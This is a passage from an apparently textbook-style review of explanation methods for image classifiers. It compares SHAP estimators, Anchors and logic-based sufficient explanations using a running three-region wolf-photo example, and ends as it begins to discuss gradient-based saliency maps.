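Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a copy of the photo that shows only one region gets the same weight as a copy that hides only one. A SHAP explanation is "local" in that it concerns one photo, but it depends heavily on how the classifier responds to nearly blank pictures.

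The SHAP surrogate is also not the closest linear imitation of the classifier. On the three-region photo, it is exact for the full photo and the all-grey picture but is off by 0.2 on four of the other masks. LIME with equal weights is off by 0.1 on all eight. Both methods give the head 0.3 and the snow 0.5 because no more than two regions interact in this example. These values would differ between the methods if the score depended on three regions at once.

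Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared explanations made with LIME's kernel and the Shapley kernel. For a decision tree that used all ten of its features, the two explanations differed even on whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

### The number of runs

The exact formula requires at least one run of the model for every possible mask, which makes $2^M$ runs, or 16,384 for 14 superpixels. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) gives 196 as the typical number of patches in a vision transformer, which would require about $10^{59}$ runs. For ensembles of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly. For other models, the values generally have to be estimated.

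Permutation sampling draws random feature orders and averages each feature's credit over them. The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error halves when the number of orders quadruples. However, each run of the model helps to estimate at most two features, the one just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of masks, so every run contributes to the estimate for every feature.

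Paired sampling is a simple change that makes both methods much better. Each mask is run together with its complement, which shows only the regions the mask hides. Similarly, each order is used together with its reverse. On the three-region photo, the order H, B, S and its reverse S, B, H are enough to give exactly 0.3, 0 and 0.5.

People used paired sampling for years before anyone could fully explain why it works so well. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) split the value function into an even part and an odd part. The even part of a mask's score is the average of the mask's score and its complement's, and the odd part is half the difference between them. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If a function gives every mask the same value as its complement, whatever a feature adds in one order it takes away in the reverse order, so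 its average credit is zero. Pairing each mask with its complement lets the regression fit the odd part separately, so the even part no longer disturbs the estimate. Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independent masks, but it did help on all the data they tried.

When drawing masks, KernelSHAP favours very small and very large sets of features, a choice that Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe as heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a set size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random set of that size. They derived this rule from leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression matters to the result. They also proved that, with a number of runs proportional to $M \log M$, the regression fits almost as well as it would with all $2^M$ masks, which limits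 the average squared error of the attributions. In their tests, the error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. Others later proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP, so the main reason to prefer Leverage SHAP is now its smaller error.

Three estimators from 2026 go further. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) replaces KernelSHAP's linear surrogate with a polynomial that has extra terms for pairs or triples of features, then splits each extra term's coefficient evenly among its features. For the three-region photo, a polynomial with pairs would recover $0.1H + 0.3S + 0.4HS$, and PolySHAP would split the 0.4 equally between $H$ and $S$. The paper also proves that KernelSHAP with paired sampling already gives exactly the same estimates as a polynomial with pairs, so extra terms improve on it only from triples onwards. With 60 or more features there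 are too many triples to fit, and the gains were modest.

OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, fits a regression using only odd terms. To choose them, it fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled scores and uses the trees to find the strongest interactions, which it then includes in the regression. Fumagalli and his co-authors compared estimators at about 100 runs per feature. The table gives mean squared errors against the exact Shapley values. The columns use different units, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

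| Estimator | Photos, 16 patches (1,705 runs) | House prices, 15 features (1,722 runs) | Crime rates, 101 features (11,126 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.0053 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.00034 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 0.000038 | 0.00000032 | not run |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.00000051 | 0.13 |

The photo classifier was a vision transformer, and the models in the other two columns were ensembles of decision trees. The newer estimators gained far more on house prices than on photos. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among five or more features hardly matter in the tree models but remain strong in the deep networks, where a surrogate with a limited number of terms misses more. On the photos, the earlier estimator RegressionMSR, which fits decision trees and then corrects for their misfit, did slightly better than OddSHAP, with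 an error of 0.000010. OddSHAP needs at least ten runs per feature to use its regression. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees.

All these methods use a rule for drawing masks that is set before any scores are known. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) use the scores so far to choose each new pair of masks. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its uncertainty, and run the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. They tested it on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features and budgets from 256 to 8,192 runs. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget, and sometimes needed about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. On one image problem with 14 superpixels it ranked first almost every time, but on another with 16 patches its average rank was between 1.8 and 2.5.

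Choosing masks this way adds computing time, up to about 15 minutes for the larger problems at 8,192 runs of the model. Rundel and colleagues' measurements suggest the method is worth the extra time when one run takes a tenth of a second or more. When a run takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP, the simpler method, reaches a given accuracy sooner, so it is likely the better choice for a fast photo classifier.

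For photos, these gains are smaller than they look. Taking the square root of the errors in the table gives a typical error per patch of about 0.011 with permutation sampling and 0.004 with OddSHAP. If the patches share a total of at most 1, their average attribution is at most about 0.06. Either error could reorder patches in the middle of the ranking but would rarely hide a dominant one. These tests also all measure distance from the exact Shapley values for a given fill, so if the fill distorts the classifier's output, a better estimator only approximates the distorted values more closely.

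### Players in a photo

The tests on images used few regions so that the researchers could compute the exact values for comparison. Fumagalli and colleagues, for instance, divided photos into 14 superpixels for a convolutional network and into 9 or 16 square blocks for vision transformers. However, a region this large may cover both an ear and the background behind it.

The SHAP library's partition explainer can produce finer maps. It cuts the photo in half, cuts each half in half again, and so on down to small blocks. It first divides the score between the two halves as if they were two players, then divides each half's share between its own two parts, averaging over the cases where the other half is visible and where it is hidden. The explainer works first on the blocks with the largest effects and stops when it reaches the user's limit on model runs. It spreads the credit for any block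 it has not divided by then evenly over that block's pixels, so the maps often show fine detail in some places and large flat rectangles in others.

The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players in groups, and can differ from the Shapley values themselves. Suppose a score rises by 0.6 only when three patches are all visible. The Shapley value gives each patch 0.2. If the first cut separates one patch from the other two, the Owen value gives that patch 0.3 and the others 0.15 each. The photo is cut along vertical or horizontal lines without regard to its content, so a patch can gain or lose credit just because of its position.

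Another approach is to train a second network to produce the explanations. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains an explainer to estimate all of an input's Shapley values in a single pass. The training uses the regression behind KernelSHAP. It draws an input and a mask, adds up the explainer's values for the visible features, and adjusts the explainer to bring that sum closer to what those features add to the model's score. Training therefore requires no correct Shapley values. In tests on tables and images, the paper reports accurate estimates, computed orders of magnitude faster than by methods that start afresh for each input. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* applies the idea to vision transformers in a method called ViT Shapley, with the network's patches as the players.

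A trained explainer network does most of its computation during training. This is worthwhile for explaining a million photos from one classifier but not for explaining ten, and a new classifier or a new fill for the hidden parts of the image requires new training. The user also has to rely on a second deep network to explain the first. Sampling methods become more accurate with more runs of the classifier, but an explainer's estimate for an unusual photo may be poor, and the user won't know unless they check it against one of the slower methods.

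### The experiments of 2017

Lundberg and Lee supported their theory with three kinds of test. The efficiency test used two decision trees, one that relied on all ten of its features and one that relied on only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated a feature's importance 200 times at each number of model runs. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than the older sampling method to come close to the true Shapley value. LIME's estimates often settled on a clearly different number. The comparison with sampling is sound but narrow. LIME is not designed to estimate the Shapley value, so its different result is not an error in the same sense.

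In the second kind of test, Lundberg and Lee checked whether SHAP's numbers match the way people assign credit. They gave online workers two small problems. Thirty people saw a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had either a fever or a cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 otherwise, and had to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. By the Shapley formula, whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the other then takes away 3, so each gets 1 on average over the two orders. Another 52 people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won a dollar for each correct answer of the best man. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, because the first two men split the first 4 dollars equally and the best man alone earns the fifth. In both problems, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method that passes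 contributions backwards through a network.

This shows that many people find the Shapley division natural when they have to divide a total and know the rule that produced it. But part of this result was built into the task, since anyone who splits 5 dollars among three men will make the shares add up to 5. The problems had two or three inputs and no images. The paper also reports only the most common answer in each group, so readers can't tell how widely the other answers varied.

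Lundberg and Lee tested the methods on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took images that a convolutional network had classified as an 8 and tried to turn them into a 3 by masking 20% of the pixels, chosen using each method's attributions. They then measured how far the odds moved from 8 towards 3. Over 20 random images, methods closer to the Shapley values moved the odds further. LIME did worse than KernelSHAP with the same 50,000 runs per image.

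Twenty images of one pair of digits is a small sample. LIME also ran in an unusual setup, with single pixels instead of superpixels, which Lundberg and Lee chose to improve its performance on this test. A method scores well on the test if it predicts the effect of masking pixels, which is close to how SHAP defines importance. The test confirms that SHAP's estimates work as intended on a small network, but a photo classifier is a much harder case.

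### Whether the axioms ask for the right thing

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the mathematics but dispute that it answers the questions people ask. They argue that the axioms describe a fair way to divide a payoff among players, and that explaining a model has a different purpose. They advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

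In the three-region photo, the head's Shapley value is 0.3, but revealing or hiding the head only ever changes the score by 0.1 or 0.5. So the value doesn't show whether the label would stay the same without the head. *Anchors* and other rule-based methods start from this kind of question, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues on logical grounds that Shapley values can even rank a feature irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one.

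Kumar and colleagues also show that the values depend on how many features the user chooses to count. In their example, a model has two features, A and B, and someone adds a third, C, that exactly copies B. The model's predictions on real data stay the same, but under a conditional value function the attributions of both A and B change, and even the combined share of B and C differs from what B had alone. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a harmless feature that coincides with it, an audit that includes C and one that omits it would produce different figures for effectively the same model.

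The same thing happens with patches of an image. Suppose a border divides the snow in two, and the classifier needs only one half to recognise it. The head is now more likely to come after some snow, so its Shapley value rises from 0.30 to 0.37, while the snow's combined value falls from 0.50 to 0.43. With four such patches, the head gets 0.42 and the snow gets 0.38 in total, so the ranking reverses even though the photo and the classifier are the same. Local accuracy prevented a shape from losing credit when the classifier needed every piece of it, but doesn't prevent this when the pieces are interchangeable.

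One reply is to drop the symmetry requirement. Kumar and her co-authors discuss a proposal to average only over feature orders that put causes before their effects. A feature that copies an earlier one then gets nothing, and the other attributions stay as they were. They object that the result depends heavily on how much the user knows about causes. The proposal also has little to offer for photos, since one patch of a photo doesn't cause another.

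Grouping the patches works better. If the four pieces of snow form one group, the Owen value gives the group 0.5 and the head 0.3, as before. But someone has to decide that the pieces belong together, and the partition explainer's straight cuts can't be relied on to keep them in one group.

A different reply is to report interactions separately instead of including them in the scores of single regions. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends the Shapley value to groups of features. For the three-region photo, it would give 0.1 to the head, 0.3 to the snow and 0.4 to their interaction. A user can work out from these numbers that the score without the head is 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for "wolf". The explanation is harder to read, though, because 14 superpixels form 91 pairs and a heat map has no obvious place to show them.

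Sarpong and Commey respond to such conflicts by saying that attributions have meaning only relative to the choices behind them, so anyone who publishes an explanation should state those choices. This answers the objection that the numbers are arbitrary. It is a weaker answer to the objection that they don't match what users want to know, because the user still has to recognise that 0.3 is an average over the orders in which features can appear, and to want that average.

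## The case for stating a sufficient rule (Anchors)

Ribeiro and colleagues published Anchors two years after LIME. It replaces LIME's list of weights with a rule of the form "if these parts of the input stay the same, the label almost never changes."

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, object that readers of a linear explanation cannot tell which other inputs it applies to. In their example, a classifier judges whether film reviews are positive. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME correctly gives the word "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to make a positive label more likely there too. The anchor for the first review is the pair "not" and "bad", which virtually guarantees a positive label, while "not" and "good" virtually guarantee a negative one. Readers can check whether a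 new review contains both "not" and "bad". If it doesn't, they know the rule gives no basis for a prediction.

### Precision and coverage

Let $x$ be the input and $y(z)$ the label that the classifier reports for an altered copy $z$. A rule $A$ is a list of conditions that $x$ meets, such as "the head is visible", and $A(z)$ is 1 if $z$ meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The perturbation distribution $D$ is the recipe for making random altered copies, and $D(z \mid A)$ is the same recipe restricted to copies that meet the rule. Then

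$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{y(z) = y(x)}\bigr], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\bigl[A(z)\bigr]$$

Precision is the share of copies meeting the rule that keep the original label. Coverage is the share of all copies that meet the rule. An anchor is a rule whose precision is at least a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy, so they estimate the precision from a sample and accept a rule only if

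$$P\bigl(\text{prec}(A) \ge \tau\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

with $\delta = 0.05$. The threshold lets the label change in up to 5% of the copies, while $\delta$ limits the risk that an unlucky sample makes a worse rule look good enough. Among the rules that pass, Anchors prefers the one with the highest coverage.

Suppose the recipe hides each region of the three-region photo with probability one half, except those the rule keeps visible. The label is "wolf" only when the head (H) and the snow (S) are both visible, whether or not the body (B) is.

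| Regions the rule keeps visible | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H and B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B and S | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| H and S | 1 | 0.25 |
| H, B and S | 1 | 0.125 |

Only the last two rules reach the threshold, and "head and snow" has the higher coverage, so it is the anchor. It shows the user that the two regions work together and that the body can be ignored. A list of weights can be misleading here. SHAP's base value and its weight for the snow add up to 0.6, which suggests that the snow alone would be enough for "wolf", but the classifier gives only 0.4 to the copy with just the snow.

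The rule doesn't show that the snow raises the score more than the head does, or that the full photo scores 0.9 rather than 0.51. The rule also depends on the score at which the label changes. If a score of 0.4 or more were enough for the label "wolf", the snow alone would be the anchor, even though every score and SHAP weight would stay the same.

### The search

A real photo has too many possible rules to test them all, so Anchors builds one step by step. It starts with the empty rule, makes one candidate for each condition it could add, keeps the candidate with the highest precision, and repeats until a rule passes the test.

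Comparing candidates requires running the classifier many times. To reduce the number of runs, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts, where one pull means making a copy that meets the rule and checking whether the label stays the same. They choose which candidates to test with an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB. It keeps an interval around each candidate's estimated precision, computed from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a supposed precision fits the observed results. Each round tests two candidates: the one with the highest estimate and, among the rest, the one whose interval has the highest upper limit. The algorithm stops when the second candidate's upper limit exceeds the first's lower limit by no more than a tolerance, which they set to 0.1. The first candidate's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's with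 probability at least $1-\delta$.

In the first round on the three-region photo, the body soon falls behind, with a precision of 0.25. The head and the snow tie at 0.5, and without the tolerance the algorithm would never finish comparing them. It picks either one, and the next round adds the other. Anchors then has to confirm that the pair reaches 0.95. A rule with a true precision below 0.95 would keep the label on 59 copies in a row less than 5% of the time. KL-LUCB requires more copies because its limits have to hold for all the candidates at once.

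A search that keeps only one rule at a time cannot undo a bad early choice, so Ribeiro and colleagues use beam search, which carries the ten best candidates into the next round. The search also stores the valid anchor with the highest coverage so far and drops any candidate with lower coverage, since adding conditions to a rule cannot raise its coverage. The search always ends because a rule that fixes the whole input has a precision of 1, though such a rule is useless as an explanation.

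Judging candidates by precision can still mislead the search. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, give the example of a classifier whose label depends only on whether two particular features are equal. Fixing both features determines the label, but fixing only one leaves the precision at 0.5, as does fixing a feature that the classifier ignores. With no difference in precision to guide it, the search may add every irrelevant feature before it has found both relevant ones. Blanc et al. say that similar examples defeat beam search.

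Their own algorithm adds the feature that most reduces noise sensitivity, the chance that the label changes when each feature has a small probability of being redrawn at random. In their example, the label changes 9.5% of the time when that probability is 0.1. Fixing one of the two important features lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect, so the algorithm picks the important features. They prove that for most inputs it returns a precise rule whose length does not depend on the total number of features.

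The proof requires yes-or-no features and uniformly random inputs. Showing or hiding each superpixel by coin flip meets both conditions, but "most inputs" then means most masked versions of the photo, and the intact photo that the user wants explained is only one of these versions. The proven limit on the rule's length is also very loose. It grows with roughly the thirtieth power of the inverse of the permitted error, so it doesn't restrict the rule's length for a photo with 50 superpixels.

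### Beagles and zebras

For photos, Anchors keeps the superpixels named in the rule and lays another picture over the rest. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, an early version of the work, argue that this makes explanations more robust than using grey or dark patches, even though the resulting images look nothing like real photos. In one example, Inception, the network from the LIME experiments, labelled a photo "zebra". When they kept the anchor's superpixels and laid a random image over everything else, the network still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. The anchor included neither the head nor all four legs, so the network was recognising a pattern that doesn't depend on either.

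The 2018 paper explains a "beagle" label in the same way, with an anchor made up of several parts of the dog. The network classified some altered images as a beagle with more than 90% confidence even though they showed the dog underwater, in the sky or with a human body. Such images show how much of the picture can change without affecting the label, which a heat map can't show. They are less informative about how the network treats ordinary photos, which don't contain combinations like a beagle's face on a human body.

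Anchors also loses its main advantage on photos. A rule about words applies to any review that contains them, but a superpixel belongs to a single photo, so the rule covers only altered copies of that photo. If the perturbation method hides each superpixel with probability $1/2$, a rule with $k$ superpixels always has coverage $1/2^k$, so preferring high coverage just means preferring fewer superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their perturbations do not allow explanations to be compared across images.

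### Simulated and real readers

The early version compared the two methods on records of people's incomes and of hospital readmissions. At any given coverage, anchors predicted the model's output on new records more precisely than LIME did. However, the models were easy to describe with rules, since two anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data.

In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated readers on three tabular datasets, covering income, rearrest after prison and loans, with three types of model for each. Each simulated reader saw one explanation and used it to predict the model's output on separate test records. With Anchors, average precision was between 93% and 100%. A reader who applied LIME's weights to every record was right 66% to 81% of the time.

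That comparison puts LIME at a disadvantage, because its explanations were never meant to apply everywhere. A second simulated reader therefore used LIME's weights only when the resulting probability was high enough, with the cut-off tuned on the test records to match the precision of anchors. This reader could predict more records than the anchor reader in five of the nine cases and fewer in the other four. So the advantage of anchors is less how many records a rule covers than that the reader can see which ones it covers. A real reader could not tune the LIME cut-off this way, because it requires knowing the answers, and the right value ranged from 67% to 91%.

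Ribeiro and colleagues then tested 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For the income and rearrest data, each student saw ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation and later a second. Before and after each explanation, they predicted the model's output for ten new records and could answer "I don't know". Each student saw LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. The students also predicted how a program would answer questions about two photos, 20 before seeing explanations and 20 after. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct and, in brackets, the percentage of cases in which students made one.

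| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Photo 1 | Photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 (79.6) | 83.1 (63.5) | 61.5 (39.8) | 68.4 (30.8) |
| One from LIME | 68.3 (89.2) | 98.1 (55.4) | 57.5 (71.5) | 76.3 (54.2) |
| One anchor | 100.0 (43.1) | 97.8 (24.6) | 93.0 (31.9) | 98.9 (27.3) |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 (78.5) | 72.9 (63.1) | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4 (62.3) | 95.8 (45.4) | – | – |

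Students were usually right when they made a prediction using anchors, and they were faster than with LIME. On the income data, they took 13 seconds on average to make a prediction after seeing one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors.

However, students with LIME answered more often. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that they got both more cases right and more wrong in every comparison. After one explanation on the income data, they were right in about 61% of all cases and wrong in 28%, while students with anchors were right in 43% and never wrong. Some of LIME's extra correct answers may be luck, since a guess between two income groups is right half the time. Still, the study supports anchors mainly when a confident mistake is worse than no answer.

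The study with students is also only indirect evidence about photos, because the explanations in its photo tasks were about the words of the question, with the photo fixed. None of the students used an anchor made of superpixels. In a similar demonstration, the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog", and the program gave that answer even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

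### Long, arbitrary and incomplete rules

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the input alters the label, so the rule has to be long. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model placed in the higher income group with a probability of 0.57. His anchor lists nine of his twelve recorded characteristics, and readers learn little from it except that the case is close. They suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. The documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes Anchors, describes the opposite case, in which the anchor is empty because the label hardly ever changes, whatever the software alters. This is typical of models trained on very unbalanced data.

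When several rules pass the test, the user sees only one. If either ear is enough for "wolf", each ear is an anchor, and a user who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the other doesn't matter. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that several rules often pass when the input is text. When a model is very confident, many short rules qualify and the software picks among them more or less at random.

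Lopardo and colleagues analysed the public Anchors software for text. By default, it replaces each word outside the rule with a meaningless token half the time, at random, and looks for the shortest rule instead of measuring coverage. They proved that an idealised version, which checks every rule, never includes words the model ignores in an anchor, but the actual software does not guarantee this. For linear models, the idealised version adds words roughly in order of their weight, adjusted for how rare they are. For neural networks, they compared anchors with the words that had the largest gradients, adjusted in the same way. The overlap (Jaccard index) was between 0.45 and 0.76, and was mostly higher when the model was unsure.

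Their most troubling result is that repeating a word can remove it from the anchor. Take a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times, the chance that the software replaces all four is 1/16, or 6%, which exceeds the permitted 5%, so the anchor needs to include the word. If it occurs five times, the chance falls to 1/32, or 3%, and the anchor is "good" alone. The software behaved this way in most of 100 runs.

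The same arithmetic applies to photos. Suppose the superpixels divide the snow into five patches, any one of which is enough for the classifier to recognise the snow. A rule that keeps only the head then has a precision of about 0.97 and counts as an anchor, even though the classifier would never label the photo "wolf" with all the snow hidden. A sufficient rule can therefore omit something essential if the random copies almost never remove all of it.

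The way the copies are made also affects the choice of anchor in other ways. If the software hid each region of the three-region photo in only 1 in 25 copies, the snow alone would have a precision of 0.96 and pass. If it always hid everything outside the rule, as the 2018 paper describes for images, any single region would have a precision of 0 and the search would have no basis for choosing its first region. Alibi can also fill hidden regions with their average colour, as the LIME software does, and if the classifier then classified the filled patch as snow, the head alone would be the anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues list realistic perturbations as an open problem for all methods that alter the input.

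### The cost of the search

In 2018, an anchor took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute. Larger models have increased that time. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 61 seconds per photo with YOLOv8, an image network, and more than eight minutes per short film review with Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

MAnchors speeds up the search by reusing earlier work. For each input, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8, such as one that keeps a cat's ears visible. When a similar photo arrives, it replaces each superpixel in the stored rule with the most similar one in the new photo and continues the search from there. On 2,000 photos from ten categories, this cut the average time to 32 seconds. With Llama 3, the time fell from 513 to 59 seconds, but the rules grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average and their coverage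 fell from 0.10 to 0.09. The method is useful for explaining many similar inputs, since the first few still require the full search.

### Sufficient reasons in logic

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object that an anchor has no logical guarantee. They prefer abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the label whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from such a set breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the label if they are free to vary. For the three-region photo, the head and the snow together form the only abductive explanation, and each alone is a contrastive explanation. In general, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so each kind can be worked out from the other.

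They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. In their example, a decision tree has four yes-or-no features, and features 2, 3 and 4 together form the only abductive explanation for the given input, so feature 1 is irrelevant. They use this definition to object that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

A variation on the three-region photo shows how Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature. Suppose the label is "wolf" when the head and snow are both visible, and also when only the body is visible. Head and snow are still the only abductive explanation, because adding just the head or just the snow to the body changes the label. But if "wolf" counts as 1 and any other label as 0, the Shapley values with a grey fill are 1/3 for each region. The body gets its 1/3 from the two of the six orders in which it appears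 first.

Conversely, a relevant feature can get a Shapley value of 0. Suppose body and snow together are also enough for "wolf". The head's Shapley value drops to 0, because it adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in another, yet head and snow are still an abductive explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such wrong rankings can occur for yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that relevant features can get exactly 0.

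One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, separates explanations that score contributions from those that look for a set of features sufficient to preserve or change the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that a crucial feature can get a value of 0. It adds that such cases disprove Štrumbelj and Kononenko's interpretation of the values, including their statement that a feature without influence gets 0.

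The last point goes too far. In the changed photo, the body influences the classifier, but not while the head and snow are visible, so the statement still holds. A value of 0 for the head doesn't contradict it either, because the statement doesn't imply that every feature with a value of 0 lacks influence. The objection is much stronger against the common habit of reading a SHAP ranking as a list of what the label depended on.

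Later work in this line of research attributes the flaws to the value function. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), they come from the usual practice of averaging the model's output over the unknown features, not from Shapley values themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) examines several replacement value functions. One gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the label and 0 otherwise. For the photo in which the body alone also counts as "wolf", this gives the head and the snow 1/2 each and the body 0, so the scores agree with the logic and still rank the features.

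*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes practical ways to compute such corrected scores. For a photo classifier, the obstacle is guaranteeing that a rule has no exceptions. Blanc and her co-authors point out that, without knowledge of the model's structure, this can require running the model on every input that fits the rule, and the number of such inputs grows exponentially with the number of features the rule doesn't fix. Anchors avoids this exhaustive check by allowing a small share of exceptions.

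## The case for reading the network's own gradients

LIME, SHAP and Anchors learn about a classifier by running it on altered copies of the photo, often a thousand times or more. The argument for gradient-based methods is that a neural network doesn't need these repeated runs, because the information can be read from its layers. One backward pass takes about as long as a few runs of the network and gives the gradients for all of the photo's roughly 150,000 pixel values. Measuring them without access to the layers would require changing each value slightly and running the network again, 150,000 times.

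Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue for gradients over perturbation methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Even for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time to measure each one's effect takes 10,000 runs of the network, and a Shapley value averages these effects over many orders. Their method, integrated gradients, needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations. They also suspect that replacing part of a photo with a fill causes false attributions, because the training data contained no such images. The difference in computation is smaller in practice, since people who use LIME or SHAP on photos normally work with superpixels. Gradient-based methods also need access to the network's internals, and they don't work on decision trees.

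Another difficulty is that a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas people usually want to know what a whole ear or patch of snow contributed to the prediction. Most gradient-based methods are attempts to solve this problem.

### The plain gradient map

Baehrens and colleagues had already explained predictions with gradients in 2009. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photos with 1,000 labels. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given photo $I_0$ a linear function approximates its score $S_c$ for label $c$:

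$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The gradient $w$ has three entries for each pixel, one per colour channel. To get one value per pixel, Simonyan and his co-authors took the entry with the largest absolute value. The result shows which pixels affect the score most when changed slightly.

The researchers tested the maps by using them to find objects. A segmentation algorithm learned the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest values and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest, then outlined the object. In a 2013 competition, this approach failed on 46.4% of the test photos, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their entry from the year before had failed on 50.0%, even though they had trained it on photos with the objects' positions marked. The new network had learned only from image labels, so its gradients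 must have contained information about position. The segmentation algorithm also contributed to the result. They added it because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

For the three-region photo, let the visibility of each region vary between 0 and 1. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial H} = 0.1 + 0.4S, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial B} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial S} = 0.3 + 0.4H$$

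At the full photo, where every region is at 1, the gradients are 0.5 for the head, 0 for the body and 0.7 for the snow. LIME gave the same weights with a very narrow kernel. They add up to 1.2, but the score rises by only 0.8 between the grey picture and the full photo, so plain gradients lack completeness. The sum is too large because the head's and the snow's gradients each include the full effect of their interaction, which is therefore counted twice.

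### Multiplying by the input

A gradient leaves out how much of a feature the photo contains. In a linear model, as Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) explain in their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the class score is a sum of weights times feature values, so each product is one feature's contribution. The same idea for a deep network gives gradient times input:

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

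In the three-region photo every region has the value 1, so the multiplication changes nothing and the attributions still add up to 1.2.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values makes the maps look sharper on real photos. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues warn in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that some of this sharpness may come from the photo, because an edge in the picture produces an edge in the product even when the gradient has none. Pixels with the value 0 also never appear in the map, so if black is 0, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background even when the network correctly recognises it.

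Smilkov and his co-authors also found that display choices change a map considerably. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps them, for example at the 99th percentile, the map may be almost entirely black. A gradient's sign can also depend on contrast with the background. Brightening a dark ball on a light background makes it less visible, so its gradient is negative, while a light ball on a dark background has a positive one. For ordinary photos, Smilkov's team got clearer maps by ignoring the sign, but this hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the label's score.

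### Guided backpropagation

Raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. One response was to change the backward pass so that only positive signals survive.

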